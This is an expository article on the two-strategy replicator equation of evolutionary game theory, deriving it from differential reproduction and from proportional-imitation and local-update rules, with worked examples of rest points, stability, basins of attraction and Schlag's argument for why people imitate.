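# The two-strategy replicator equation: its derivation from imitation and how fitness shapes its equilibria

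## What the equation says

The replicator equation is a differential equation that describes how the make-up of a population changes when some of its members do better than others. Biologists apply it to animals that inherit different ways of behaving, and economists to people who pick up one another's habits. In the simplest case two ways of behaving, or strategies, compete. Call them A and B. The equation then reads

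x' = x(1 - x)(f_A - f_B).

Here x is the share of the population using A, a number between 0 and 1, and x' is the rate at which that share changes. The remaining share, 1 - x, uses B. A payoff is what one individual earns, and the fitnesses f_A and f_B are the average payoffs of A-users and B-users. So A spreads when its users earn more on average than B-users, and shrinks when they earn less. Because f_A and f_B may depend on x, the spread of A can change the fitness advantage that caused it.

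Taylor and Jonker (1978) introduced the equation in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics* to describe how the mix of strategies in a population changes over time. Five years earlier, in their work on animal conflict, the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price had defined an evolutionarily stable strategy as, roughly, one that a small group of deviants cannot displace once everybody uses it. Their definition identifies states where a population can settle, but not how it moves when it is in some other state. Peter Schuster and Karl Sigmund named the equation in 1983. Sigmund (1984) explains in *A Survey of Replicator Equations* that they took the name from Richard Dawkins, who used "replicator" for anything that gives rise to copies of itself and comes in variants whose properties can affect the number of copies. Such a general word suited the equation because geneticists,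 ecologists, chemists studying the origin of life and students of animal behaviour had all arrived at equations of this type independently, the geneticists in the 1930s.

### From growing numbers to a changing share

The shortest derivation starts from two types that reproduce at different rates. Let N_A and N_B be the numbers of A-users and B-users, and suppose that offspring always use their parent's strategy. Each type grows in proportion to its own size:

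N_A' = f_A N_A and N_B' = f_B N_B.

Fitness now has a definite unit. It is the number of individuals that each existing individual adds per unit of time, net of deaths. Let N = N_A + N_B be the total, so that x = N_A/N. The quotient rule gives

x' = (N_A' N - N_A N') / N² = x(N_A'/N_A - N'/N).

The term N_A'/N_A is just f_A. The term N'/N is the growth rate of the whole population, which equals its average fitness, M = x f_A + (1 - x) f_B. Hence

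x' = x(f_A - M).

In Taylor and Jonker's equation, which covers any number of strategies, the per-head growth rate of each strategy's share is its own fitness minus the average fitness, M. With two strategies, M = x f_A + (1 - x) f_B, so f_A - M = (1 - x)(f_A - f_B). Multiplying this rate by x gives the two-strategy equation, dx/dt = x(1 - x)(f_A - f_B).

For example, the two forms give the same result for a population of 300 A-users with fitness 0.05 and 700 B-users with fitness 0.02. The A-users add 15 individuals per unit of time and the B-users add 14, so the population of 1,000 grows by 29 and the average fitness is 0.029. The first form gives x' = 0.3 × (0.05 - 0.029) = 0.0063, and the second gives x' = 0.3 × 0.7 × (0.05 - 0.02) = 0.0063. The B-users' share falls even though their number grows.

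Births are one source of the equation. Imitation is another, since people who copy those who earn more can produce exactly the same x'.

The factor x(1 - x) measures how mixed the population is. It equals half the chance that two individuals drawn at random use different strategies. It peaks at 0.25 when the population splits evenly and drops to 0.0099 at x = 0.01 or x = 0.99, so x changes slowly when nearly everyone uses the same strategy, even when the gap in fitness is large. The other factor, D(x) = f_A(x) - f_B(x), is A's fitness advantage. Since x(1 - x) is positive whenever both strategies are present, the sign of D(x) determines whether A gains or loses.

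Only the difference between the two fitnesses matters, so adding the same amount to both leaves x' unchanged. Sigmund (2011), in *Introduction to Evolutionary Game Theory*, points out that this amount may even vary with the state of the population. Suppose a disease takes 0.06 off both fitnesses in the example, leaving -0.01 and -0.04. Both types now shrink, the A-users by 3 per unit of time and the B-users by 28, but x' is still 0.0063, so the A-users' share grows while their number falls. Doubling both fitnesses, however, doubles D, and the population passes through the same states in half the time.

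### A constant advantage, and one that changes

The equation becomes simpler still in terms of the odds of A, the ratio x/(1 - x), which is the same thing as N_A/N_B. The logarithm of N_A grows at rate f_A and the logarithm of N_B at rate f_B. Subtract one from the other:

d/dt ln(x/(1 - x)) = f_A - f_B = D.

If D is constant and positive, the log-odds of A rise linearly and the odds grow exponentially. Suppose D = 0.1 and A starts at 1 percent of the population, with odds of 1 to 99. A reaches 50 percent when its odds reach 1, which takes ln(99)/0.1, or about 46 time units. After half that time, A is still at only 9 percent. Going from 50 to 99 percent takes another 46 units, and going from 99 to 99.99 percent takes about 46 more. A's share therefore follows an S-curve, changing slowly at both ends and quickly in the middle.

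Starting rarer delays A only slightly. If A starts ten times rarer, at 0.1 percent, it reaches one half after 69 units of time, only 23 later. A never takes over completely, because the log-odds would have to become infinite for B's share to reach exactly zero. Since the log-odds change at a finite speed, no strategy present at the start dies out in finite time.

When fitness is constant, the type with the largest growth rate takes over, however rare it is at first, and all the others vanish unless they are exactly tied with it. Sigmund called such equations "almost trivial" in 1984, but the result was a problem for the chemists Manfred Eigen and Peter Schuster, who were studying self-copying strands of RNA and DNA. If each strand copies itself at its own fixed rate, the information in all but one of them is lost. So they turned to networks in which some molecules speed up the copying of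 others, so that a molecule's growth rate depends on what else is in the mixture.

Fitness of that kind is population-dependent: f_A and f_B change with the state of the population, most often with x. Wherever payoffs come from dealings with other members, this is the natural case, because the mixture determines whom one is likely to meet. The textbook chapter *Replicator Dynamics* has an example with animals that share food and animals that grab it. Two sharers who meet get 2 units each. A sharer who meets a grabber gets 1, and the grabber gets 3. Two grabbers fight and get nothing. If x is the share of sharers and animals meet at random, a sharer earns 2x + (1 - x) on average and a grabber earns 3x, so

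D(x) = 1 + x - 3x = 1 - 2x.

Sharing has the higher fitness while sharers are in the minority and the lower fitness once they are in the majority, so neither strategy takes over the population. A constant D cannot produce this reversal.

Fitness can depend on x even when the advantage does not. If f_A = 1.1x and f_B = 1.1x + 0.1, both strategies do better as A becomes more common, but D is -0.1 at every x. The share of A then falls along the same S-curve in reverse.

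### Rest points, stability and basins

Solving the equation is seldom necessary. Most of what one wants to know can be read off the line from 0 to 1.

The rest points are the values of x at which x' = 0. Both x = 0 and x = 1 are always rest points, because when only one strategy is present, there is no other strategy to imitate, even if the missing one would do far better. Between them, the rest points are where D(x) = 0, meaning that both strategies do equally well. The sharing example has one interior rest point, at x = 1/2.

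Between neighbouring rest points D keeps one sign, provided it varies continuously, so x moves one way along the whole stretch. Draw an arrow to the right wherever D is positive and an arrow to the left wherever it is negative. Mark a rest point with a filled circle if the arrows on every side of it point towards it, and with an open circle otherwise. For the sharing example the picture, running from x = 0 on the left to x = 1 on the right, is

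○ → → → ● ← ← ← ○

with the filled circle at 1/2. A filled circle is a stable rest point, or point attractor: after a small disturbance the population returns to it. At an open circle some small disturbance, perhaps a single deviant in a population that was unanimous, starts a movement away.

An interior rest point is stable when D is positive just below it and negative just above it. If the signs are reversed, the population moves away from it on either side. The point x = 0 is stable when D is negative for small x, meaning that a few A-users do worse than the B-users. The point x = 1 is stable when D is positive just below 1.

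The slope of the right-hand side, g(x) = x(1 - x)D(x), also shows whether a rest point is stable, and how fast the population approaches or leaves it. At an interior rest point the slope of g is x(1 - x) times the slope of D; at x = 0 it is D(0), and at x = 1 it is -D(1). If the slope is negative, small disturbances shrink exponentially at that rate; if it is positive, they grow. In the sharing example the slope at 1/2 is 0.25 × (-2) = -0.5, so a population that starts at 0.6 should be at about 0.5 + 0.1 × e^(-0.5) = 0.561 after one unit of time. The chapter's step-by-step calculation also gives 0.561. If the slope is exactly zero, this test is inconclusive and one has to go back to the signs.

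Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, use "stable" in a weaker sense, for a rest point where a population that starts nearby stays nearby. They call the point attracting if the population converges on it, and an attractor if it has both properties. When D is zero everywhere, every x is a rest point that is stable but not attracting, because a disturbed population stays where the disturbance left it. Here, as in Taylor and Jonker, "stable" means that the population comes back after a disturbance. Taylor and Jonker also observe that with two strategies, leaving aside cases of zero slope, a rest point is stable in this sense exactly when it meets Maynard Smith and Price's criterion. With three strategies, a population can settle at a point that the criterion rejects.

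The set of starting states from which the population ends at a given attractor is its basin of attraction. On a line basins are easy to find. They are intervals, and open circles mark their borders. In the sharing example every mixture of the two strategies lies in the basin of 1/2. For a case with two basins, let A be a messaging service that is worth more to each user the more people use it, and suppose D(x) = x - c, where c is the extra cost of A over its rival. With c = 0.3 the picture is

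● ← ← ○ → → → → → ●

and the open circle at 0.3 is a threshold. A service that starts with 29 percent of the market dwindles to nothing, and one that starts with 31 percent takes nearly everybody. The same rule, with the same costs, produces opposite outcomes, and only history tells them apart.

As c rises slowly, the threshold moves to the right and the basin of x = 1 narrows. At c = 0.95, a market that belongs wholly to A can still recover from losing 4 percent of its users, but not from losing 6 percent. At c = 1 the threshold reaches the end of the line and x = 1 stops being stable. From then on every arrow points left, and once a few users switch to the rival service, A's share declines to zero. A market that A holds entirely shows no visible change as c rises from 0.3 to 0.99, yet the small further increase to 1 makes it unstable while barely changing D. This is a bifurcation, a change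 in the number or stability of rest points (or of cycles, in systems that have them) as a parameter passes a critical value. Rest points can also meet in the interior of the line and vanish together, but only if D is curved.

### What the equation takes for granted

The derivation treats x as a smooth function of time, but in a population of 100, x moves in steps of 0.01, and partly by chance. Hofbauer and Sigmund therefore assume an infinitely large population, or else read x as an expected value over many populations. The difference between the equation and a finite population matters most when a strategy is rare. For D = 0.1, in the equation a newcomer always spreads, but a real newcomer may die before it has any offspring.

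Random mixing makes the chance of meeting an A-user equal to x, so a single number can describe the whole population, but dropping this assumption can change the outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) describes a model by Martin Nowak and Robert May in which players on a square grid interacted only with their neighbours. In one run, a cooperator earned 1.1 from another cooperator and nothing from a defector, while a defector earned 1.2 from a cooperator and 0.1 from another defector. These payoffs give the constant D = -0.1 worked out above, so under the replicator equation cooperation declines towards zero. On the grid, cooperators and defectors both persisted, and some patches alternated between the two.

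The equation also leaves out mutation. Offspring keep their parent's strategy and nobody tries strategies at random, so a strategy that is absent stays absent. If even a few offspring of B-users switched to A by accident, x = 0 would in general no longer be a rest point. Strict copying from one parent fits asexual organisms best, though Sigmund argues that in many important examples the main features of the model still hold under sexual inheritance.

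Finally, D must depend only on the present x, not on past values of x, the state of the environment, or the population size N. Crowding lowers fitness in most real populations, but if it lowers f_A and f_B by the same amount, the effect cancels and the equation for x holds exactly however N changes. If crowding hurts one strategy more than the other, x' depends on N as well, and x alone is no longer enough to predict how x will change.

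## Deriving the equation from imitation, step by step

Deriving the replicator equation from births requires that offspring keep their parent's strategy. People change their habits within a lifetime, so for them the equation needs another justification. One could postulate that the growth rate of a strategy's share is proportional to the difference between its fitness and the average. Helbing, in *A stochastic behavioral model and a 'microscopic' foundation of evolutionary game theory*, calls this a "macroscopic" foundation. It describes the population as a whole but doesn't specify how individuals must behave for the equation to hold.

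The physicist Dirk Helbing had already found a rule for individuals that fills the gap. When two people meet, they compare how well they are doing. The one doing worse switches to the other's strategy with a probability proportional to the difference, and the one doing better keeps their strategy. Helbing (1991) gives the rule as an example on the closing pages of *Interrelations between Stochastic Equations for Systems with Pair Interactions*, a long paper on statistical physics that appeared in a journal in 1992. The rule is now called proportional imitation. *Evolutionary games on graphs*, a review by Szabó and Fáth, credits it to the economist Karl Schlag, though it also cites Helbing.

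### The process

A population has M individuals, each using strategy A or B. (M no longer stands for the average fitness.) Each individual gets a payoff from a game played with others in the population. One step of the process runs as follows.

1. Draw one individual at random. This is the focal individual, who may change strategy.
2. Draw a second individual, the model, from the other M - 1.
3. Compare their payoffs. If the model earned more, the focal individual copies the model's strategy with probability (model's payoff - focal individual's payoff)/Δ. Otherwise nothing happens.

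Here Δ is the largest possible difference between an A-user's payoff and a B-user's payoff, which keeps the probability from exceeding 1. The individual being copied never changes strategy, and copying someone with the same strategy has no effect. So x changes only when one individual copies another who uses a different strategy, and it then moves up or down by 1/M.

Each step takes 1/M of a unit of time, so one unit contains M steps and each individual is focal once per unit on average, whatever the population size. If steps had a fixed length instead, a population of a million would change a thousand times more slowly than one of a thousand, and in the limit of infinite M the population would not change at all.

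### When people compare average payoffs

The derivation is shortest if everyone has played everyone else before comparing payoffs. Each A-user then has the average payoff f_A and each B-user the average payoff f_B, and luck does not affect either.

Let i be the number of A-users, so that x = i/M. For x to rise by 1/M, the focal individual must use B, the model must use A, and the focal individual must copy. The probabilities of these three events multiply:

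T_up = (1 - x) × i/(M - 1) × max(D, 0)/Δ.

The expression max(D, 0) equals D when D is positive and 0 otherwise, because B-users copy A-users only if A pays better. For x to fall by 1/M, the focal individual must use A, the model B, and B must pay better:

T_down = x × (M - i)/(M - 1) × max(-D, 0)/Δ.

One of these two probabilities is always zero, since the users of the worse strategy do all the switching. The part that comes from drawing the pair is the same in both. It is i(M - i)/(M(M - 1)), which equals x(1 - x) × M/(M - 1). Subtracting therefore leaves

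T_up - T_down = M/(M - 1) × x(1 - x) × [max(D, 0) - max(-D, 0)]/Δ.

For any number u, max(u, 0) - max(-u, 0) = u. If u is 3, the left side is 3 - 0, and if u is -3, it is 0 - 3. Helbing uses this identity to complete his own derivation in *A Mathematical Model for Behavioral Changes by Pair Interactions*. The identity reduces the bracket to D, so the difference in how the rule treats gains and losses disappears from the equation.

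The expected change of x in one step is (T_up - T_down)/M. The step lasts 1/M, so the expected change per unit of time is T_up - T_down itself. As M grows, the factor M/(M - 1) tends to 1 (at M = 100 it is already 1.01), and the result is

x' = x(1 - x)D/Δ.

The fitnesses also become simpler when M is large. Suppose an A-user receives payoff a when meeting another A-user and b when meeting a B-user. Since nobody plays against themselves, an A-user in a finite population earns (a(i - 1) + b(M - i))/(M - 1) on average. For large M this becomes ax + b(1 - x).

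The calculation so far gives an expected change, while the equation describes an actual one. To get from one to the other, we consider a stretch of time long enough to contain very many comparisons but short enough that x stays nearly constant. *Group-Level Imitation May Stabilize Cooperation* (2025) uses the same approach in its own version of the derivation. Suppose a player earns 1 on meeting the other strategy and 0 on meeting the same one. At x = 0.3, an A-user meets B-users 70 percent of the time, so f_A = 0.7, f_B = 0.3 and D = 0.4. Since Δ = 1, x' = 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.084. In a population of a million, a hundredth of a unit of time contains 10,000 comparisons. About 840 of them should end with a B-user switching to A, give or take about 30, so x rises only from 0.3 to about 0.30084. These random deviations shrink relative to the population as M grows.

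The derivation can also start from an infinite population and skip the steps, as in *An Analysis of Logit Learning with the r-Lambert Function* (2024), which writes x' as inflow minus outflow. B-users meet an A-user with probability x and switch at a rate equal to the payoff gain, so the inflow is (1 - x) × x × max(D, 0), and the outflow is x × (1 - x) × max(-D, 0). Subtracting gives x' = x(1 - x)D. Helbing also works with rates. Because a rate, unlike a probability, can exceed 1, Δ does not appear.

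The constant Δ changes only the speed. The earlier example of sharers and grabbers had D = 1 - 2x, as does the game just described. But a grabber can earn 3 when a sharer earns 1, which makes Δ = 2, so under this process the population of sharers and grabbers passes through the same states at half the speed. Measuring time in units of Δ removes the constant. Doubling all payoffs also doubles Δ and leaves the speed unchanged, whereas doubling all fitnesses in the derivation by births doubled the speed.

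This derivation relies on strong assumptions about what people know. Helbing assumes that individuals know from experience what their strategy earns on average, and that they learn the other person's average in conversation. He also assumes that members of the same group cooperate enough to tell each other the truth. He expects no imitation between groups with conflicting interests, because outsiders will not share their experience and may measure success differently. Getting a reliable average also takes time, so *Group-Level Imitation May Stabilize Cooperation* requires the population to play at least about as many games between successive comparisons as it has members.

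### When people compare the results of a single game

People often see only another person's latest result. Fontanari (2024), in *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation*, shows that this is enough to derive the replicator equation. Every individual plays one game against a randomly chosen opponent, and the focal individual compares its payoff from that game with the model's. The two have very probably not played each other.

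A player's payoff now depends on which opponent they happen to meet as well as on their strategy. An A-user earns a against another A-user and b against a B-user, while a B-user earns c against an A-user and d against another B-user. Let α be an A-user's payoff (a or b) and β a B-user's payoff (c or d). Let I_α be the number of A-users who have just earned α, and J_β the number of B-users who have just earned β.

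Fontanari follows one particular individual and asks how likely this person is to use A after the next step. Let P be the probability that the person uses A now, P_α the probability that the person uses A and has earned α, and Q_β the probability that the person uses B and has earned β. Ten mutually exclusive events end with the person using A:

| Event | Number of cases | Probability of each case |
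|---|---|---|
| The person uses A, and someone else is focal | 1 | P × (M - 1)/M |
| The person uses A and is focal, and the model also uses A | 1 | P × 1/M × (i - 1)/(M - 1) |
| The person uses A with payoff α and is focal, the model uses B with payoff β, and the person keeps A | 4 | P_α × 1/M × J_β/(M - 1) × [1 - max(β - α, 0)/Δ] |
| The person uses B with payoff β and is focal, the model uses A with payoff α, and the person switches to A | 4 | Q_β × 1/M × I_α/(M - 1) × max(α - β, 0)/Δ |

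The four cases in each of the last two rows are the four combinations of α and β. Without the term max(β - α, 0)/Δ, the first three rows would add up to exactly P, because a person who uses A and never switches away still uses A. The change in P over one step is therefore the gain from the last row minus the loss in the third:

change in P = 1/(M(M - 1)Δ) × Σ [Q_β I_α max(α - β, 0) - P_α J_β max(β - α, 0)],

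where the sum runs over the four combinations.

The law of large numbers enters at this point. Nothing distinguishes one individual from another at the outset, so P_α and Q_β are the same for everybody. If the population is very large, the share of individuals who use A and have earned α should equal the probability that any one of them does so. Fontanari therefore replaces I_α by M × P_α and J_β by M × Q_β. Both products in the bracket then contain the same factor, M × P_α × Q_β, and what remains is max(α - β, 0) - max(β - α, 0). By the same identity as before, with u = α - β, this is simply α - β. Dividing the change by the length of the step, 1/M, and letting M go to infinity gives

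dP/dt = (1/Δ) Σ P_α Q_β (α - β).

The remaining work is averaging. In a very large population P is the share x. The ratio P_α/x is the chance that a randomly chosen A-user has earned α, and Q_β/(1 - x) is the corresponding chance for a B-user. The sum is thus x(1 - x) times the average gap between a random A-user's payoff and a random B-user's. The average of a difference is the difference of the averages, f_A - f_B, so once more

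x' = x(1 - x)D/Δ.

In the example at x = 0.3, an A-user has earned 1 with probability 0.7 and a B-user with probability 0.3. When an A-user and a B-user compare results, the A-user is ahead with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and the B-user with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. In the remaining 42 percent of cases they tie and nobody switches. The difference between the two probabilities of being ahead is 0.40, which equals f_A - f_B, so x' = 0.21 × 0.40 = 0.084, the same as with average payoffs.

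The number of people switching in each direction is different, though. In 10,000 steps of a population of a million, about 1,029 people now switch from B to A and 189 from A to B, so the net change is again 840. Some of those 189 gave up the better strategy because they had been unlucky, or because the person they met had been lucky.

The sharing game provides a check in which the payoff gaps have unequal sizes. At x = 0.3, a sharer earns 2 with probability 0.3 and 1 with probability 0.7, while a grabber earns 3 with probability 0.3 and 0 with probability 0.7. The sharer's average lead over the grabber, counted as zero when the sharer is behind, is 0.3 × 0.7 × 2 + 0.7 × 0.7 × 1 = 0.91. The grabber's average lead, counted the same way, is 0.3 × 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.3 × 2 = 0.51. The difference is again 0.40.

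The averaging works because the copying probability is proportional to the gap, so one large gap counts as much as several small ones that add up to it. Fontanari notes that a nonlinear function of the gap would not give the replicator equation.

### How solid the proof is

Fontanari describes his proof as "admittedly non-rigorous". The weak step is the replacement of I_α by M × P_α. The textbook law of large numbers assumes independent events, but people who copy one another are not independent. If you took up A because I used it, our strategies are now linked. Helbing's 1991 paper explicitly assumes that any two individuals are statistically independent, which physicists call molecular chaos. He remarks that this holds approximately if interactions are weak or if something soon destroys the links they create. In a large, well-mixed population, any two particular people hardly ever meet,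 which is a good reason to expect the links to be negligible, but not a proof.

Counting pairs, instead of following one person, leaves less to assume. Consider the situation after everyone has played. The chance that the focal individual is a B-user with payoff β and the model an A-user with payoff α is J_β I_α/(M(M - 1)). The chance that the roles are reversed is the same. The two one-sided terms therefore combine into α - β for every such pair, exactly and at any population size, and

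T_up - T_down = M/(M - 1) × x(1 - x) × (A-users' average payoff in this round - B-users' average payoff in this round)/Δ.

Averages in a single round differ from f_A and f_B by chance, but the expected difference between them is again exactly D. Large numbers are then needed only to go from an expected change to an actual one, as in the derivation with average payoffs. Theorems cover that step. *Part V. Agent-based models vs ODE models*, from an open textbook on simulating such games, cites 2003 work by Michel Benaïm and Jörgen Weibull and concludes that equations of this type approximate the individual-based process well over finite time spans if the population is large enough.

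The same chapter lists the single-game version among the known sources of the replicator equation and attributes it to a 2019 publication by Izquierdo and colleagues. Fontanari thus adds an elementary proof of a known result, though he says only that a simple and accessible proof seemed to be lacking.

He also has another argument for comparing single payoffs. In some games, such as one in which a group votes and the majority wins, A-users and B-users earn the same on average, although their payoffs in any one game differ. If people compared averages, nobody would ever switch and the population would stay where it started, whereas people who compare single results keep switching in both directions. The replicator equation gives x' = 0 in either case, so the disagreement concerns only the random movement that the equation leaves out.

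### Copying a worse strategy now and then

Under Helbing's rule nobody copies a person who is doing worse. Traulsen, Claussen and Hauert (2005), in *Coevolutionary Dynamics*, drop this restriction. Their starting point was the Moran process, a standard model of births and deaths in a population of fixed size, which selects individuals for reproduction in proportion to their fitness. Applied to imitation, it would require perfect information about the whole population. In their "local update" rule two randomly chosen individuals compare average payoffs, and the focal individual switches to the model's strategy with probability

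1/2 + (w/2) × (model's payoff - focal individual's payoff)/Δ.

The number w, greater than 0 and at most 1, measures the strength of selection. If the payoffs are equal, the focal individual copies the model with probability one half. If the model has the lower payoff, the probability falls below one half but need not reach zero.

The derivation follows the same path as before. Traulsen and colleagues draw both individuals from the whole population, so the chance of a B-user comparing with an A-user is exactly x(1 - x), and

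T_up = x(1 - x) × [1/2 + (w/2) × D/Δ],

T_down = x(1 - x) × [1/2 - (w/2) × D/Δ].

The two halves cancel, the payoff terms add, and in the limit of a large population

x' = w x(1 - x)D/Δ.

This is the same equation with time rescaled by w. In the example at x = 0.3 with w = 1, a B-user who compares with an A-user switches with probability 0.7, and an A-user who compares with a B-user switches with probability 0.3. The difference is 0.4, so x' is 0.084, as under Helbing's rule. With w = 0.1 the probabilities are 0.52 and 0.48, and x' is a tenth as large. Individuals then switch almost at random, but a very large population still follows the same path, ten times more slowly.

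Traulsen and colleagues apply the rule to a game in which cooperating lowers the cooperator's payoff by c and raises the other player's by b. Defectors have a constant advantage of c, and Δ is b + c, so the share x of defectors obeys x' = w × c/(b + c) × x(1 - x). For b = 1, c = 0.5 and w = 0.9, the coefficient of x(1 - x) is 0.3, and defectors take ln(9)/0.3, or about 7.3 units of time, to grow from 10 to 50 percent of the population. Their share follows an S-curve, as it always does under a constant advantage.

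Their own proof is more elaborate than the subtraction above. It tracks the probability of every possible number of A-users and expands the resulting equation for large populations. This yields T_up - T_down plus a noise term that shrinks as one over the square root of the population size. According to *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025), this standard method does not extend easily to two populations that differ in size and learning speed. The paper therefore derives its equations directly from the probabilities of a rise and a fall.

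Fontanari objects to the local update rule because copying the more successful, and not the less successful, is a key feature of social learning. He also grants that success is hard to judge in real life, and he mentions problem-solving experiments in which a rule with some noise describes imitation best. The dispute does not affect the equation, because the two rules give the same x' at w = 1. The path of x in a very large population therefore cannot be used to tell whether people sometimes copy those who do worse. The equation is also the same whether the payoffs are averages or single results. Under the local update rule, the probability of switching is a constant plus a multiple of the payoff gap, so luck averages out as it does under Helbing's rule.

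Traulsen, Claussen and Hauert (2006), in *Coevolutionary dynamics in large, but finite populations*, consider a variant in which the model copies the focal individual whenever the focal individual does not copy the model. Every comparison then leaves both people with the same strategy, and the share moves twice as fast along the same path.

That paper also extends the rule to any number of strategies. Users switch from strategy j to strategy k at a net rate of w x_k x_j (f_k - f_j)/Δ, where x_k and x_j are the strategies' shares. Summing over all j gives w x_k/Δ times f_k minus the average fitness, which is Taylor and Jonker's equation apart from the constant factor w/Δ.

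### Payoffs earned in groups

Many games have more than two players. Suppose each individual plays in a group with N - 1 others drawn at random from the population, and the payoff depends on the individual's own strategy and on how many of the others use A. That number ranges from 0 to N - 1, so an A-user can have up to N different payoffs, and so can a B-user.

Fontanari's derivation carries over without change. The sum over α and β simply has more terms, because no step relied on there being only two values of each. The result is still x' = x(1 - x)D/Δ, and only the formula for fitness is new. If a_k is an A-user's payoff when k of the others use A, then in a very large population

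f_A(x) = Σ C(N - 1, k) x^k (1 - x)^(N - 1 - k) a_k,

where k runs from 0 to N - 1 and C(N - 1, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of N - 1. The formula for f_B is the same, with the B-user's payoffs in place of a_k.

Suppose, for instance, that groups of three face a job that one person can do for everybody. The job is worth 1 to each member, and A-users do it at a cost of 0.4 each, even if another A-user is in the group. An A-user always earns 0.6. A B-user earns 1 if at least one of the other two uses A, and nothing otherwise, so f_B = 1 - (1 - x)² and

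D(x) = (1 - x)² - 0.4.

Here Δ is 0.6, the payoff gap between an A-user and a B-user whose group left the job undone. At x = 0.2, a B-user earns 0 with probability 0.64 and 1 with probability 0.36. A B-user who compares payoffs with an A-user copies with probability 0.64 × 0.6/0.6 = 0.64, and an A-user who compares payoffs with a B-user copies with probability 0.36 × 0.4/0.6 = 0.24. The difference is 0.40, which equals D/Δ = 0.24/0.6. This gives x' = 0.16 × 0.40 = 0.064. The share of A-users grows until D reaches zero at x = 1 - √0.4, about 0.37.

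In two-player games, D is always a straight line in x. In groups of three it can be a parabola, as it is here, and in groups of N it can be a polynomial of degree up to N - 1.

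## Which imitation rules give the replicator equation and which do not

Proportional imitation leads to the replicator equation, but that gives nobody a reason to imitate this way, and copying whoever did better would be simpler. The economist Karl Schlag asked which rule a person with very little information ought to choose, and derived proportional imitation as the answer. Schlag (1994), *Why Imitate, and if so, How?*, did this for players who meet opponents from a second population, as buyers meet sellers. Schlag (1996), a revision with the same title, began with a simpler case, in which each action's payoff follows fixed probabilities whatever other people do. The argument appeared as a journal article in 1998.

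### What a poorly informed person should do

In each round everyone chooses an action, earns a payoff that depends partly on luck, and then sees the action and payoff of one other person. People forget earlier rounds. They do not know the payoff probabilities, only that every payoff lies between certain bounds, such as 0 and 3. A rule can therefore use only a person's own action and payoff and those of the person they observed.

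Schlag requires a rule to be improving, meaning that it never lowers a person's expected payoff from one round to the next, whatever the probabilities and whatever the rest of the population is doing. People calculate this payoff by assuming that nobody else changes their action and that they are equally likely to be in the position of any member of the population.

People should therefore either keep their action or copy the one they saw. Those two actions may be equally good while every other action always gives the minimum payoff, so trying something else could lower the expected payoff. This applies even to a person who has just earned the minimum, because that may have been bad luck.

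The requirement also settles how often people should copy. Let A pay 3 with probability p and otherwise 0, and let B always pay 1. A is the better action if p is above 1/3. Let G be the probability that someone who earned 1 copies someone who earned 3, minus the probability of copying when the roles are reversed. Let H be the same difference for someone who earned 0 and someone who earned 1. When A-users and B-users compare payoffs, the net tendency to switch towards A is

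pG - (1 - p)H.

This must not be negative when p is above 1/3, nor positive when p is below 1/3. It changes smoothly with p, so at 1/3 it must be zero, which gives G = 2H. A gap of 2 has to count exactly twice as much as a gap of 1. Schlag's theorem extends this to all payoffs. A copying rule is improving exactly when, for every pair of actions,

(probability of copying) - (probability of copying if the roles are reversed) = s × (model's payoff - own payoff).

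The constant s lies between 0 and 1/R, where R is the highest possible payoff minus the lowest. If s were larger, the left side would exceed 1 when the payoff gap is largest. People who know no bounds on payoffs must therefore use s = 0, and in expectation they can do no better than never switching.

Copying whoever did better fails the test because it makes G and H both 1. The net tendency towards A is then 2p - 1, which is negative when p is below 1/2. For p = 0.4, A earns 1.2 on average and B earns 1, but the A-user does worse in 60 percent of comparisons. A-users who meet B-users therefore switch with probability 0.6, and B-users who meet A-users switch with probability 0.4. Under proportional imitation with R = 3, a B-user switches with probability 0.4 × 2/3 = 0.8/3 and an A-user with probability 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.6/3. If everybody copies whoever did better, the share of A falls from 50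 to 10 percent in ln(9)/0.2, or about 11 units of time. Under proportional imitation, it rises from 10 to 50 percent in about 33.

Copying whoever did better does work in some circumstances. If luck affects every action's payoff in the same way, the better action is also ahead more often. Schlag finds that copying whoever did better is the best rule when people can compare average payoffs.

Many improving rules remain. When an A-user and a B-user observe each other, their combined expected gain is s × D², so a larger s is better in every environment, and the best rules have s = 1/R. Among these, proportional imitation is the only one under which nobody ever copies a person who did worse, and it involves the least switching. The local update rule of Traulsen and colleagues, in which people sometimes copy those who do worse, also has s = 1/R if selection is at full strength and R replaces Δ.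 The two rules are therefore equally good by Schlag's main criterion, and proportional imitation is better only on the tie-break.

If everyone uses one of these best rules and observes a random member of a large population, x should grow by about x(1 - x)D/R per round. This is the replicator equation in discrete steps, because all of Schlag's individuals revise at once. Schlag proves that the approximation holds for any fixed number of rounds.

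### How much depends on the premises

Schlag justifies ignoring other people's changes by arguing that, if people seldom see anyone else's result, a person who does see one is probably the only one about to switch. That is reasonable for a single step, but it can mislead badly over many steps when fitness depends on x. In the earlier game, where cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 0.5 and raises the other player's by 1, each switch to defection raises the switcher's expected payoff, given what the others are doing at the time. But as everybody follows this rule, the average payoff falls from 0.5 to 0. In a game, then, Schlag's requirement guarantees only a better reply to the present state of the population.

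The assumption that people may be in anyone's position also matters, because it lets one person's expected gain offset another's loss. If a rule had to protect each person from an expected loss given their current action, nobody would switch, since that action might already be the best. Schlag motivates the assumption by supposing that each newcomer replaces a randomly chosen member and takes over that member's action.

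Sampling must be symmetric, meaning that I am as likely to observe you as you are to observe me. This fails if some people are more famous than others. In the sharing game at x = 0.3, sharers had an average lead of 0.91 and grabbers one of 0.51. If people noticed each grabber twice as often as each sharer, the flow towards grabbing would be proportional to 2 × 0.51 = 1.02 and the flow towards sharing to 0.91, so grabbing would spread even though sharers earn more on average.

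Symmetric sampling is enough for a rule to be improving, but the replicator equation needs more. People who live on a circle and observe only their nearest neighbours sample symmetrically, but their chance of seeing an A-user no longer depends only on x. It also matters whether people copy those they have just played. In *Effects of sampling interaction partners and competitors in evolutionary games* (2018), each player meets k partners and chooses one of them as the person to copy. Suppose A-users earn 1 from each other and 0 from B-users, while B-users earn 0.6 in every game. With k = 4, if the person to copy is drawn from the whole population, A spreads when x is above 0.6. If that person is a partner, one of the A-user's four games was against the B-user in the comparison and earned the A-user nothing. The A-user's expected total is then 3x, compared with 2.4 for the B-user, so the threshold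 rises to 0.8. The difference between the thresholds disappears as k grows.

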